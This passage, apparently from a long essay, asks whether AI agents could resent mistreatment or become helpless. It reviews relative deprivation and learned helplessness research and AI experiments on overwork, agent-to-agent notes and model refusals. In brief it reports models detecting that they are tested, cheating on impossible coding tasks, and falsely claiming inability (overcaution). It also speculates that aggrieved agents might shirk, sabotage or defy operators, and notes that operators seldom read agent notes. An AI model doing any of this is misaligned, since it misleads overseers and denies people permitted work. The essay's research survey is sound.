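Any agent that tracks what it is due and what it can get could compute the gap between them without feeling anything. Smith and colleagues insist, though, that the gap alone isn't relative deprivation. They describe the theory as basically one about emotion, in which an unfair comparison makes people angry and the anger leads to action. They point out that people who consider a disadvantage legitimate are unlikely to resent it, however large it is.

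### Weak correlations

Testing Gurr's formula would mean asking people what they think they deserve and what they think they can get. Gurr instead used national figures, such as trends in trade, the cost of living and economic growth, and news reports of crop failures and unemployment. Smith and colleagues object that we can't tell from such figures what any individual thought or felt. Drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for whole populations is called the ecological fallacy. It was also one of the weaknesses of using cotton prices to explain lynching.

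Critics of the theory also relied on national figures. In 1972 David Snyder and Charles Tilly examined collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960 and found that swings in economic hardship did not account for it. Smith and colleagues list this among the findings that went against relative deprivation. But if national figures can't confirm a theory about what people think they deserve, they can't refute it either. Snyder and Tilly did show that hardship is a poor predictor of violence, which is a problem for anyone who reads Gurr as saying that economic data can forecast unrest.

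Survey questions also often failed to measure what people thought they deserved. One popular method asks people to place themselves on a ladder whose top rung is the best possible life. Their answers show how far they are from what they would like, which may differ from what they think they deserve. When a researcher asked employees at a manufacturing company for one pay plan that they expected and another that would be just, they drew up quite different plans.

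For their 2012 review, Smith and colleagues found more than 860 studies and excluded about three quarters of them, mostly because the researchers had never asked individuals about a specific comparison. The remaining 210 studies had 186,073 respondents. The average correlation between relative deprivation and the outcomes was 0.11, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how people felt or behaved.

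The strict selection probably didn't cause this weak result or hide a weaker one. Studies that inferred deprivation from society-wide figures averaged 0.51, as one would expect if averaging over millions of people removes most individual variation. Experiments in which researchers created the deprivation averaged 0.21. Those experiments are better evidence about cause and effect, but Smith and colleagues left them out because nobody had asked the participants whether they felt deprived.

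Smith and colleagues think the theory is sound and the measures were bad. They found significantly stronger relationships between deprivation and outcomes in studies that asked about anger or unfairness, that matched personal deprivation with personal outcomes and group deprivation with group ones, and that used more reliable questions. This defense is reasonable, but it narrows the theory, because being angry that you have less than your neighbor predicts what you will do somewhat better than just knowing it, which hardly predicts it at all.

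### The emancipation of the serfs

Russia in 1861 is a better test of Tocqueville's idea than national economic trends, because a single reform affected some peasants and not others. Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs largely out of fear, having warned nobles in Moscow in 1856 that serfdom would end from below if the state did not abolish it from above. Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen chose this case in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (2015) because much about it favored the view that reform calms people.

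The reform gave serfs their personal freedom at once, but not the free land many had hoped for. A landlord could sell them the fields they worked, which they would pay the state for over 49 years, or keep the fields and charge for their use. Landlords drew up most of the charters that set the terms. Peasants had not signed about half of the 73,195 charters in effect at the start of 1863.

Finkel and colleagues counted disturbances in 45 provinces from 1851 to 1871, using chronicles that Soviet historians had compiled from the archives. They compared the landlords' peasants with peasants on state and royal land, most of whom had gained better conditions two decades earlier. A bad harvest, or an official who started writing more reports, should affect the count for both groups. The historians might have exaggerated the unrest because they were looking for class struggle, but they looked for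 it among all peasants.

In 1861 and 1862, refusals by the landlords' peasants to accept the terms of liberation, pay for land or work the landlord's fields rose by 720%, while refusals by other peasants fell slightly. Some of the increase may reflect the Interior Ministry's more frequent reporting on peasant affairs from 1858, but the rate among the landlords' peasants still more than tripled compared with the three years before emancipation. After 1862 the rate fell to 21% below its 1850s level, although the remaining disturbances were larger than before and more often brought in troops.

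Refusing to plow someone's field falls short of rebellion, but theft and violence also increased sharply among the landlords' peasants. The government needed more than 80 regiments to restore order. In Chernigov, where more than 26,000 peasants protested, armed villagers attacked the soldiers.

Finkel and colleagues think the peasants were disappointed with a reform that the nobility had shaped to its own advantage, and that emancipation also raised their hopes of what they could win by acting together. Many peasants believed that the tsar was on their side and that the nobles were cheating them, so they may have expected him to reward resistance. Unrest over the terms of emancipation was greatest where fertile soil made the land worth fighting for, and where village communes already organized the work.

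The serfs' disappointment is relative deprivation in Gurr's sense, since they got more than they'd had but less than they expected. Their hopes are a different kind of explanation, because people who expect to gain from resistance have a reason to resist whether or not they are resentful. The chronicles can't fully separate the two explanations. They give a cause for only 57% of events, and nobody asked the peasants what they thought they deserved, so the study would not have met the standard Smith and colleagues set for a test of relative deprivation. The reform may also have left some peasants materially worse off, and they could have been angry about that without raised expectations.

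Two of the researchers, Finkel and Gehlbach, later formalized this logic in *The Tocqueville Paradox*. Their model treats a reform as an implicit contract that local people with a stake in the old system have to carry out. A more ambitious promise makes these local people deliver more, but it also makes rebellion more likely, because citizens judge what they get against what the government promised. *Reform and Rebellion in Weak States*, also by Finkel and Gehlbach, gives examples from outside Russia. The abolition of feudalism increased unrest in the French countryside, and the end of tax farming in the Ottoman Empire provoked disturbances among the people it should have helped.

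### Whether an AI could meet the conditions

It isn't obvious whom a language model would compare itself with. It might be other instances of the same model, a competitor's model, or the people who used to do the job. Power shows how much the choice matters with the example of migrants who take work that locals refuse. They tend to compare their lives with the ones they left behind, while their children compare themselves with classmates and often feel deprived. Similarly, a model that compared itself with human employees might find it odd to work all night without pay, while one that thought of itself as software would not. A model might make the human comparison because people wrote nearly all the text about work that it learned from.

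Comparison affects some models' choices. *neuralFOMO* (2025) tested for envy-like behavior by having models make decisions while comparing themselves with other models. Some models tried to get the largest payoff, whereas others tried to do better than their opponents, and the results varied with the context and the opponent. Envy isn't quite relative deprivation, because one can envy a rival who deserves to win. Envy is also directed at the rival, whereas a theory of rebellion needs a grievance against whoever set up the contest.

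Entitlement is the condition that developers can influence most directly. Suleyman's warning against teaching a model that it may be owed something makes sense on this theory, since a model with no idea of what it is owed can't feel that it has received less. Marks and colleagues' worry that such training could backfire also applies. Self-blame matters too. Assistants apologize readily, and if apologizing affects a model the way the belief that you reap what you sow affected the Irish, an apologetic model should be slow to resent anyone.

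The J-curve also requires memory of a better past. An instance can't miss better conditions unless something in its context records them, such as the beginning of a very long session, a file of notes, or a message from another instance.

Agents could judge their treatment against a promise instead of a memory. Suppose a company tells its agents that they may decline abusive work, but a customer's software ignores them when they do. Unlike agents who were promised nothing, they would have a clear standard and an obvious shortfall, much as the serfs did. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test by promising some agents 10 units of something and others 20, then giving them all 12.

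An agent incapable of resentment might still respond to comparisons. If it sees another agent get more computing time by refusing to work without it, it learns that refusing can work. To distinguish this from resentment, a researcher could let the agent see another agent do better in a way the first agent cannot copy.

### The overwork experiment

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, published by Free Systems in February 2026, is the closest thing to a direct test with AI systems. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist whose research network is Free Systems, ran the experiment with the economists Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen. They tested whether an AI agent's political attitudes depend on its working conditions, without giving the agents any ideological prompting.

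The instructions told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a four-person text-processing team. Its job was to summarize a technical document using a strict rubric. The researchers ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four conditions independently.

| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Work | The manager accepts it quickly with clear feedback, or rejects adequate work through five or six rounds without saying what is wrong |
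| Pay | Equal, unequal by performance, unequal by coin flip, or higher for a system operated by a human |
| Manager | Respectful and collaborative, or curt and hierarchical |
| Stakes | No mention of consequences, or a warning that low performers may be "shut down and replaced" |

The researchers tested all 32 combinations. Afterward, each agent rated survey statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements covered the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, labor unions, whether merit is rewarded, and what companies owe to AI. The agents also wrote tweets and opinion pieces about their experience.

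Grinding work made the models more likely to question the legitimacy of the system. Their answers changed most on the statement "Society needs radical restructuring". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was initially the least progressive of the three, grinding work also increased support for redistribution and unions, criticism of inequality, and the belief that AI companies should treat their models fairly. The other two models' views on these issues did not change. In the tweets and opinion pieces, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the political words that most distinguished the agents given grinding work from the others.

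Unequal pay and a rude manager made no big difference, which surprised Hall and his colleagues and counts against relative deprivation theory. The coin-flip condition had most of the factors that should cause resentment under the theory, since teammates were paid unequally and only because of luck, and Stouffer's airmen had been resentful over smaller disadvantages.

A defender of the theory could reply that the agents couldn't spend the credits and so may not have wanted them, and wanting the thing is one of the theory's conditions. The pay treatment was also much weaker than the work treatment. An agent learned about its pay once, after the task was over, but received up to six rejections. These objections are fair, though nobody would have raised them if the coin flip had mattered. A better experiment would pay agents in something that helped them with their task, such as extra attempts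 or more time.

The absence of grievance in the survey is harder to explain away in the case of the rude manager. The curt messages came from the person giving the orders, and popular writing about mistreated AI mostly imagines this sort of treatment. If a bad tone were enough to produce a grievance, the survey should have shown some sign of it.

It's less clear what grinding work did, because the condition combined repetition, failure and arbitrary rejection, and also left more text in the agent's context. Miller would say someone kept blocking the agent's goal. Folger could point to the procedure, since it's easy to imagine a fairer one in which the manager explains what is wrong. Neither account requires the agent to compare itself with a better-off colleague. The experiment had no control for the extra text, such as the neutral replies Jhaveri and colleagues used. Giving agents clear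 reasons in each of five rounds of revision would show whether they were reacting to the extra work or to the lack of an explanation.

The changes were also small, between 2% and 5% on the scale from 1 to 7, or at most about a third of a point. Free Systems argues that they look more substantial in standardized terms, and reports a Cohen's d of −0.6 for Sonnet, a medium to large effect by the usual conventions. But Cohen's d divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread of answers within them, so it can also be large because the spread is small. A shift of a third of a point with a d of that size means that Sonnet's answers typically varied by only about half a point.

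News coverage made the result sound stronger. ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’. Stanford experiment shows why* described mistreated agents that demanded collective bargaining rights. Some agents did write such things when the researchers asked for opinion pieces. But the experiment measured only what agents said about politics, not whether they then worked less hard, refused a task or damaged anything. Hall and his colleagues hypothesize that agents who think the system is unfair may be more likely to shirk or sabotage, and say they plan to study this. On a scale from complaint to revolt, a survey answer about restructuring society is at most a rather general complaint.

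### Notes to later instances

AI agents increasingly keep notes so that new instances can use what earlier ones learned. The researchers ran a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions to test whether such notes also pass on attitudes. After agents had gone through the working conditions, the researchers asked them to write a brief note to a future instance that would work in a different setting, covering the most important things they had "noticed, learned, or realized". New agents then received the notes and did the easy version of the job.

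The notes seldom mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. Agents whose predecessors had done grinding work still expressed more radical attitudes on average, although their own work was easy. The researchers call this result preliminary.

These agents had notes from earlier instances, which gave them aremembered past that a new instance normally lacks. The new instance was better off than the one that left the note. Relative deprivation theory therefore predicts that it would be satisfied, like migrant workers who judge their lives against the country they left, but the survey showed the opposite.

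A simpler explanation is that having a complaint about arbitrary rules in its context makes a model more likely to give critical answers, whoever wrote the complaint. Giving some agents the same note with a human worker's name on it would help test this. If the effect were just as large, it would have little to do with the agent's own history.

In one of the notes, Gemini 3 Pro warned its successor about systems that enforce rules arbitrarily and told it to "remember the feeling of having no voice". It recommended that the successor look for a way to appeal and, if there was none, guard itself against frustration and "simply execute the task as given". The note seems resentful, but its last piece of advice is to comply, which a reader expecting class struggle may miss.

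The notes could still cause trouble for companies. Hall and his colleagues point out that operators are unlikely to check them closely, since agents write them for other agents. Deleting every note that sounds like a complaint might also remove useful information, such as the fact that a certain manager rejects good work without giving reasons.

### The persona explanation

Hall and his colleagues think an agent given grinding work starts to adopt the persona of someone who does that kind of work. The training text is full of people complaining about their jobs, and the agent writes similar complaints. This is the imitation route, and it fits the experiment well in one respect, since the agents' vocabulary of unions and hierarchy plainly comes from human politics. Hall and his colleagues don't claim that their agents were conscious, or that they became radical in the way a person does.

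The persona explanation fits the pay result less well. People complain about unfair pay and rude bosses at least as much as about repetitive work, so a model imitating mistreated workers should have reacted to all three. Five rejections may be a stronger cue than one sentence about a coin flip, but the persona explanation must then specify which cues matter, or it could explain any result. It also leaves open why Sonnet changed its views on redistribution and unions when GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did not, though all three presumably learned from similar text. Post-training is the most likely reason.

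Some agents also showed in their writing that they knew they were in a study. An agent that suspects an experiment on working conditions can easily guess what the experimenters hope to see, especially when a survey about unions comes right after a string of pointless rejections. In April 2026, Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* reported that the network's agents sometimes detected tests in its other research too. One of its researchers had begun an experiment in which he or she told some models that people would review their reasoning, to see whether being watched changes what they do.

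ThePrint reported that a more controlled follow-up was under way. No results from newer models seem to have appeared since, and the three models in the original experiment are several releases old. Their successors might react more strongly or more weakly, or might just be better at recognizing the setup.

### Punishing unfairness to others

Models react strongly when an experimenter asks them to judge unfair divisions of money between other people. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 1,017 people in a game about dividing money. One player splits 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points can accept the split or give up between 0 and 9 points to wipe out the first player's earnings. Neither the observer nor the second player gains points from this.

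The models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unequal, and less as punishment became more expensive. The models behaved more as if they were applying a rule. They left an even split mostly alone, started punishing at 16 to 14, and did so about as often at 16 to 14 as at 20 to 10. The cost mattered less to them than to people, and GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four, even punished more when it cost more. (OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before answering, were closer to people.)

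*Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) used a similar game with dollars instead of points. Of the five models in that experiment, DeepSeek-V3 punished the most, often regardless of how the players had divided the money.

Liu and colleagues think that something like emotion drives the punishment. They asked the models to rate how good or bad they felt, and how strongly, on scales from −100 to +100. In three of the four models, worse feelings correlated with more punishment, and the correlation was stronger than in people (−0.73 in o3-mini, for example, compared with −0.19 in people). Both models and people punished less when they weren't asked for the rating. Liu and colleagues take this as the first causal evidence that emotion guides moral decisions in language models.

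However, they changed a question rather than an emotion. Asking a model how bad it feels about a split suggests that there is something to feel bad about, and a model that has just answered "−60" will look inconsistent if it then accepts the split. The same may be true of people, but there is independent reason to think that their anger exists. Steering a model's activations, as Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues did with task badness, would be a better test, because it changes the internal state without changing the prompt. The low sensitivity to how many points a model gives up is unsurprising, because the points are worth as little to it as the credits in the overwork experiment.

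The observer's punishment isn't resentment of its own lot, because it starts with 10 points however the other two divide theirs and loses some only by choosing to punish. Researchers who study people make the same distinction. Smith and colleagues excluded a survey of men's dissatisfaction with women's lower pay because the men were objecting to someone else's disadvantage. The punishment isn't rebellion either, since the rules of the game allow it and its target is another player.

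A strict sense of fairness could still set an AI against the people in charge of it. A model that punishes a 16-to-14 split between strangers, at its own expense, might also object to how its operator treats customers or staff. It might act on that objection even if it had no complaint about its own treatment, so treating the model better would not prevent this.

To test whether models also resent their own treatment, researchers could have the same model watch a 20-to-10 split in some rounds and receive the 10 in others. It would have to give up the same number of points to punish in either role. If it punished equally often in both, it would be enforcing a rule. Only punishing more often when it received the 10 would be evidence that it resented its own treatment. The points would also have to be exchangeable for something the model could use, or the result would be open to the same objection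 as the coin flip.

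## Learned helplessness

People and animals that are treated badly often do nothing about it, even when escape would be easy. One psychological explanation is learned helplessness, in which they become passive after experiencing outcomes they could not control. If mistreatment made AI systems helpless, we should expect poor work and silence from them rather than revolt.

### The dogs in the harness

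The classic experiment is in Seligman and Maier's *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967). They strapped two groups of dogs into hammocks, with a panel on each side of the head, and gave each dog 64 shocks to the hind feet, about 90 seconds apart. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. (Seligman and Maier excluded two dogs that never learned to.) For the second group, pressing a panel did nothing, and each shock lasted as long as the first group's average at the same point in the session. A third group skipped this stage.

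In a yoked design, two subjects get the same shocks but only one can control them, so any later difference between the subjects must come from having or lacking control.

A day later, each dog went into a box divided by a shoulder-high barrier. In each of ten trials, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. The dog could escape by jumping over the barrier. Dogs that had controlled the earlier shocks failed to escape 2.63 times on average, about the same as dogs that had never been in the harness (2.25). The yoked dogs failed 7.25 times on average, and six of the eight failed at least nine times. Some of them jumped the barrier once or twice and then went back to sitting through the shocks.

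Seligman and Maier argued that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference. More exactly, for every action the dog could take,

P(shock ends | action) = P(shock ends | no action)

A dog that expects its actions to keep having no effect has no reason to try. It will also be slow to notice when one of them starts to work.

In a second experiment, dogs learned to escape shocks in the box before they received any inescapable shocks in the harness. In the harness, they pressed the useless panels more than inexperienced dogs did, and they still escaped when they returned to the box. Another group, whose first shocks in the box were inescapable, was not protected, so the protection came from having had control over the shocks and not just from familiarity with the box.

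### How people explain their failures

Similar experiments produced helplessness in students. In one by Donald Hiroto in 1974, some students could stop a loud noise by pressing a button four times, and others couldn't stop it. Later, everyone could stop the noise by moving a lever, but the typical student who had lacked control sat and listened. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that unsolvable problems and inescapable noise each made students worse at both escaping noise and solving anagrams.

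Unlike dogs, people ask themselves why they failed. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, argued that the answer determines how far the helplessness spreads. A person finds that nothing works, settles on a cause, expects to keep failing because of it, and stops trying. The cause can be internal or external, lasting or temporary, and general or specific. A student who fails a math exam and blames low intelligence will expect to fail the verbal exam and next year's exams too, while one who blames a badly printed question paper has no reason to expect further failure.

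Attributing failure to an internal cause also lowers self-esteem. A father who can't save his child from incurable leukemia may give up, but he won't think less of himself, because nobody else could have succeeded. Abramson and colleagues call this universal helplessness. They call it personal helplessness when others could have succeeded, as when a student fails an exam that everyone else passed.

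One of their examples is a student who thinks the testing company sets unfair tests. The student has a grievance, but the theory predicts that he or she will give up, because the cause is general and lasting. So helplessness can leave a grievance in place while removing the belief that acting on it would help.

Learned helplessness may not require suffering. Abramson and colleagues list three effects of expecting to have no control: trying less, learning more slowly, and feeling depressed. They cite experiments in which subjects who received good things regardless of what they did also tried less and learned more slowly, though probably without becoming sad. In principle, an agent with no feelings could show the first two effects without the third.

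*Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors* (2026) describes simulated agents, much simpler than language models, that stopped acting under chronic adversity because they predicted that every available action would end badly. The study calls this behavior both learned helplessness and rational. It doesn't require feelings, but it sounds more like caution than like the helplessness of the yoked dogs, which had learned that pressing the panel made no difference, not that it made things worse.

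### The theory turned around

In 2016 Maier and Seligman concluded that they had got the theory backwards. They now think that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and that animals learn that they have control. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) explains why Maier and Seligman changed their minds.

The evidence comes mostly from male rats, some of which could end shocks to the tail by turning a wheel. Shock activates a cluster of serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, which inhibit escape and increase fear. If the rat has control, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets those cells. When researchers silenced this part of the cortex, rats with control learned to turn the wheel as quickly as ever but later behaved like yoked rats, which had no control. When researchers activated it in yoked rats, those rats later escaped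 well.

Temporary oversensitivity in some brainstem cells also explains why helplessness lasts only two or three days after inescapable shock, which would be puzzling if the animal had learned a fact about the world. The protection gained from controlling shocks lasts much longer. Rats that controlled shocks as adolescents were still protected 56 days later, as adults. In another experiment, control over shocks protected rats from the effects of a defeat by another rat a week later.

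Female rats learned to turn the wheel as well as males did, but control didn't protect them, apparently because they learned the response as a habit. When researchers blocked one kind of dopamine receptor in the females' prefrontal cortex, the learning shifted to the circuit that males use, and control protected them too.

### What mistreatment predicts after the revision

Under the 1967 theory, a mistreated animal resists until it learns that resistance is useless. Whoever is in charge has to teach that lesson, and a newcomer who hasn't learned it might fight back. Under the revised theory, prolonged mistreatment makes the animal passive without any learning, and it resists only if it has learned that it can change what happens to it.

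The revised theory predicts more trouble from subordinates who have had some success than from those who have been treated worst. Some of the rat experiments support this. Inescapable shock made rats less aggressive, which counts against the idea that frustration breeds aggression. A week after the shocks, rats competed for the one warm spot on a cold floor. Those that had controlled their shocks won more time there than the yoked rats or the unshocked rats, which did about equally well. Baratta and colleagues think that control had made the winners more persistent, not more aggressive. Rebellion also takes persistence, though competing for a warm spot is very different from rebelling.

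The original theory requires only that an AI expect its actions to make no difference, and any system that learns from consequences could form that expectation. The revised theory traces passivity to a stress response in the brainstem. A language model has no brainstem, so uncontrollable mistreatment shouldn't make it passive unless something else in it plays the same role. Experience of control might still change the model.

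### A button game for two copies

It's hard to test any of this by talking to a model, because the model was trained on text about it. When researchers gave GPT-4 a story about a car accident or an ambush followed by an anxiety questionnaire, it scored as highly anxious, but it may just have given the answers that usually follow such stories. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled out this explanation. They point out that rats in shock experiments have never read a description of helplessness, and they recommend inducing states in machines through what happens to them, without describing the state in the input.

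Schulz (2026) ran an experiment of that kind in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*. He trained two identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, on a two-turn game. The model answers A or B at each turn and may get a reward after the second. The starting model already knew to answer B and then A.

For the copy with control, answering B then A earned a reward 90% of the time, and any other sequence earned one 10% of the time. The yoked copy got the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies lost a fifth of a reward for answering B on the first turn, which stood in for the effort of pressing the panel. Each copy played 512 times, and Schulz trained eight pairs.

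The yoked copies behaved a little like the dogs, which had stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. Copies with control answered B then A in 4,039 of their 4,096 plays, while yoked copies did so in only 634. The yoked copies' most common answer was A then A, which was rational because B carried a penalty and gained them nothing.

Schulz then cleared the context, so that neither copy could read its own history, and reset the training procedure, so that only the weights carried over. Both copies learned a version of the game with new buttons, X and Y. Schulz ran it separately with each of the four possible sequences as the rewarded one.

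Copies with control learned faster in all eight pairs. Their average gain was 4.02 points larger (95% confidence interval 2.76 to 5.16), where a point is a hundredth of a reward after costs. Practice on the old answer can't fully explain this, because they also learned faster when the new game rewarded XX or YY, which matched nothing they had been rewarded for. On those two sequences, they started behind their twins but were well ahead after four training steps. By step 16, both copies had reached the same level, close to the maximum, so control affected how fast they learned but not the level they reached.

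The result held up in eight new starting models that Schulz trained (3.02 points) and in a model about three times the size (3.90 points). It was weakest in the new starting models when the game rewarded the reverse of the old sequence, with a difference of only 0.61 points and an interval that included zero. All the copies had kept practicing that sequence in a second game during training, so they had less left to learn.

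### Benefit or damage

A difference between the twins could mean that having control helped one copy or that lacking control harmed the other. Schulz therefore trained reference copies, which serve the same purpose as the dogs that were never shocked. These copies practiced the second game like all the others but learned nothing from rewards.

| | With control | Yoked | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
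| Dogs: failures to escape in ten trials | 2.63 | 7.25 | 2.25 |
| Model copies: gain relative to reference copies, in points | +3.81 | +0.56 | 0 |

Yoked copies did no worse than reference copies. They did 0.56 points better, though the interval (−0.22 to 1.50) includes zero. Nearly all of the difference between copies with control and yoked copies therefore came from a benefit of control, whereas in the dogs nearly all of it came from harm to the yoked animals.

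So the yoked copies weren't helpless, if that means being worse off than before, and this counts against applying the 1967 theory to these models. Schulz thinks the benefit of control fits the revised theory, but adds that the mechanism can't be the same because the copies have no stress response for control to suppress. He leaves open whether animals with control also do better than untrained animals. The rats in the contest for the warm spot did, though they gained persistence rather than speed of learning.

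The first experiment also left open whether the copies with control did better because they had practiced giving different answers from their twins during training. To check, Schulz trained further copies on those answers, without the play-by-play rewards. They gained 3.35 points over the reference copies, which is most of the earlier 3.81-point gain.

In a second experiment, he therefore gave both copies the same practice. He wrote all the answers in advance, and both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same answers in the same order, with the same number of rewards. Two of every eight plays were B then A. One copy was rewarded for those two plays, and the other for two plays chosen without regard to the answer. Pressing B carried no penalty.

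The new task had a different format and three turns with three options each. In all 16 pairs, the copy whose rewards had followed the answers learned the task faster. Its advantage was 8.67 percentage points in the probability of giving the full correct answer (interval 7.71 to 9.45). The first experiment used a different measure, so this doesn't mean the effect was twice as large here.

Neither copy had chosen any of its answers, so "control" in this experiment means only that the rewards depended on what the copy did. An animal psychologist would accept that definition, but it's further from what most people mean by control over their lives. The dependence itself may also not be what matters. One copy's rewards consistently pushed its answers in the same direction, while the other's pushed them in no consistent direction, and Schulz says that consistency alone might be enough. The second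 experiment compared only these two kinds of copy, so it can't show whether one gained or the other lost.

### From the button game to mistreatment

Schulz measured how fast a model learns, and a model that learns slowly hasn't necessarily stopped trying. The copies had to answer every time, so they couldn't be passive as the dogs were. The worst outcome in the game was a missed reward or a small loss. Nothing in it resembles an electric shock or an abusive user, and the revised theory is specifically about the effects of prolonged aversive events. The models were also tiny by current standards, and Schulz trained only part of their weights.

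The effect is also stored in the weights, which change only in training, so a user who insults a deployed model ordinarily changes only the context of one instance. If control matters in the way Schulz found, the concern is with developers rather than users, because developers' graders may score the same answer differently from one day to the next. He suggests that such noise could slow later learning. That would include learning from corrections, so a model with less control over its scores in training might be harder to fix without being any more rebellious.

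A yoked version of the overwork experiment by Hall and his colleagues, in which a manager rejected adequate work without saying why, would be closer to mistreatment. One agent's rejections could depend on the quality of its work, while a second, yoked agent received the same number regardless of quality. Both would then move to a fair manager. If the yoked agent put in less effort than an agent with no history, that would look like helplessness, but an increase in complaints alone would not.

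### "This functionality is not available"

Some behavior of language models already looks like helplessness. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes an 86-turn conversation in which a model readily analyzed outside companies and fictional organizations. When asked to do much the same task for its own provider or its internal policies, it repeatedly said that it couldn't. Lee calls this "learned incapacity" and suggests that it comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards the answers people prefer. If answers on sensitive topics earn low rewards, the model learns to withhold them.

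Lee also gives a formula for the tendency to refuse:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(A − C)))

Here A is the pressure to be cautious, C is the model's competence at the task, and β is how sharply refusals respond to the gap between them. When A is much larger than C, P is close to 1. But Lee infers A and C from the conversation, including the refusals they are supposed to explain, so the formula describes the pattern and can't be tested against it.

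Lee offers all this as an analogy and makes no claim about what goes on inside the model or how common the behavior is. One conversation couldn't support such claims anyway. The analogy fails on the most important point, which is control. The yoked dogs' actions had no effect on the shocks. If Lee is right about the cause, the model's answers had a large effect on its rewards and it learned which ones were rewarded, so a model trained this way corresponds to the dog that had control.

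The word "can't" makes the model's statement look helpless. But a shop assistant who tells a customer that the computer won't allow a refund may be able to give one, and nobody would conclude that the assistant had lost the will to act. Likewise, the model's statement may be false without being a symptom of anything.

### Repeating a call that just failed

Some agents seem unable to learn from failure, much as the yoked dogs did not learn from their occasional successes. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied what small models do after a tool call fails. A tool call is the line of text an agent writes to operate other software. In a simulated office, for example, an agent might leave out a required detail when creating a calendar event and get an error message. The software running the agent normally adds both the failed call and the error to the agent's context so that it can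 try something else.

After a call failed, the six models Gumaan tested became more likely to make the same call again. When they had four possible calls to choose from, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the most likely next word, they produced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Two of the six never repeated it exactly, including Qwen3-0.6B, the model in Schulz's main experiments, though its probability of repeating the call also rose.

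A discouraged agent might behave like this, but so might one that doesn't understand the error. To separate the effect of seeing the call from that of reading that it had failed, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral message that only acknowledged the call. Seeing the call alone produced 83% of the increase. Language models tend to copy text already in their context, which here included the failed call.

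The results of the remedies fit this explanation. Telling the models not to repeat a failed call didn't help. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting all record of the failure should have helped if the agent was discouraged, but it worked worst, because it put the agent back in exactly the situation that had led to the mistake, and the agent made the mistake again.

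Unlike the dogs, which stopped acting, these agents keep acting in the same way. Within each model family, the larger model copied less, but Gumaan tested nothing above 1.7 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the models that companies use for serious work. *Hell or High Water* (2025) found a related problem in larger models, which often failed to find a backup plan even after receiving an error message with instructions to try a different function. Bigger open-weight models did much better than smaller ones, and all of the models tested are now old.

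### Compliance without giving up

A model that does whatever people tell it to might seem like the best example of helplessness, but giving up requires something to give up. The dogs struggled at first and then stopped. To show that an obedient model is helpless, a researcher would need evidence that it once tended to resist, and that it stopped because resisting made no difference. Post-training that rewards obedience gives it a different history, in which obeying made a difference every time. Like Schwitzgebel's Klara, the model may have no suppressed wish to do otherwise. (People who obey may have other reasons too, such as fear.)

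Models that fail repeatedly don't reliably become passive. In experiments on impossible coding tasks, many of them ended up cheating to get a result instead of giving up.

The difference between helplessness and trained compliance matters if people later give an AI more freedom. A helpless agent might start to resist once it learned that resistance works, so its years of good behavior would be poor evidence of how it would act in the future. An agent trained to comply has no such latent resistance, though new training or a new persona could still change its behavior.

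The dog experiments suggest a way to tell learned helplessness from a trained refusal rule. A researcher could take a model that says it can't do some harmless task, get it to do the task once, and let it see that the result was fine. A model that was only following a trained rule about when to refuse might well go on to do similar tasks. One that resembled the yoked dogs would go back to saying it can't, even after seeing that it could. The researcher would have to repeat the test, describing the successful attempt without showing it, because Gumaan's results suggest that a small model might continue only because it could copy the earlier answer.

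## Why oppressed groups often comply

People who put up with bad treatment may have given up, as the yoked dogs did, but they may also be resisting secretly, hiding their opinions until it is safe to voice them, or have come to think the arrangement is fair. These explanations are hard to tell apart while the people in charge are strong, but they predict different behavior once that control weakens. The history of slavery is a useful test because it includes both situations.

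### Resistance out of sight

The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Everyday Forms of Resistance* (1989) that most of what powerless people do is missing from accounts of political conflict, which mostly concentrate on riots, strikes and revolutions. Where open defiance is impossible or deadly, they work slowly, pilfer, pretend not to understand, or agree to orders they don't carry out. Many of these methods have an open counterpart with the same aim. For example, soldiers who want a war to end can mutiny, or they can slip away at night. The quiet version is safer and needs no formal organization, though it depends on neighbors staying silent.

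Scott studied Malaysian villages that owed an Islamic tithe, a tax of one tenth of the harvest. Payment was voluntary until 1960, when the provincial authorities began to take over. Nobody rioted, petitioned or protested, but some farmers never registered their land and others underreported their crop. The rice they handed over was often damp, sprouting or mixed with straw and stones. In one local sample, the state received less than a fifth of what the law required, or under 2% of the harvest.

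The farmers resented a tax that spared businessmen and many landlords and returned no grain to the village poor. Scott argues that they weren't just trying to keep their rice, because most of them still voluntarily gave tithe gifts to poor relatives, neighbors and religious teachers. Their evasion was a mild form of rebellion, since they were acting covertly against the authorities over a grievance. It worked partly because the ruling party needed the farmers' votes and didn't want to prosecute thousands of them.

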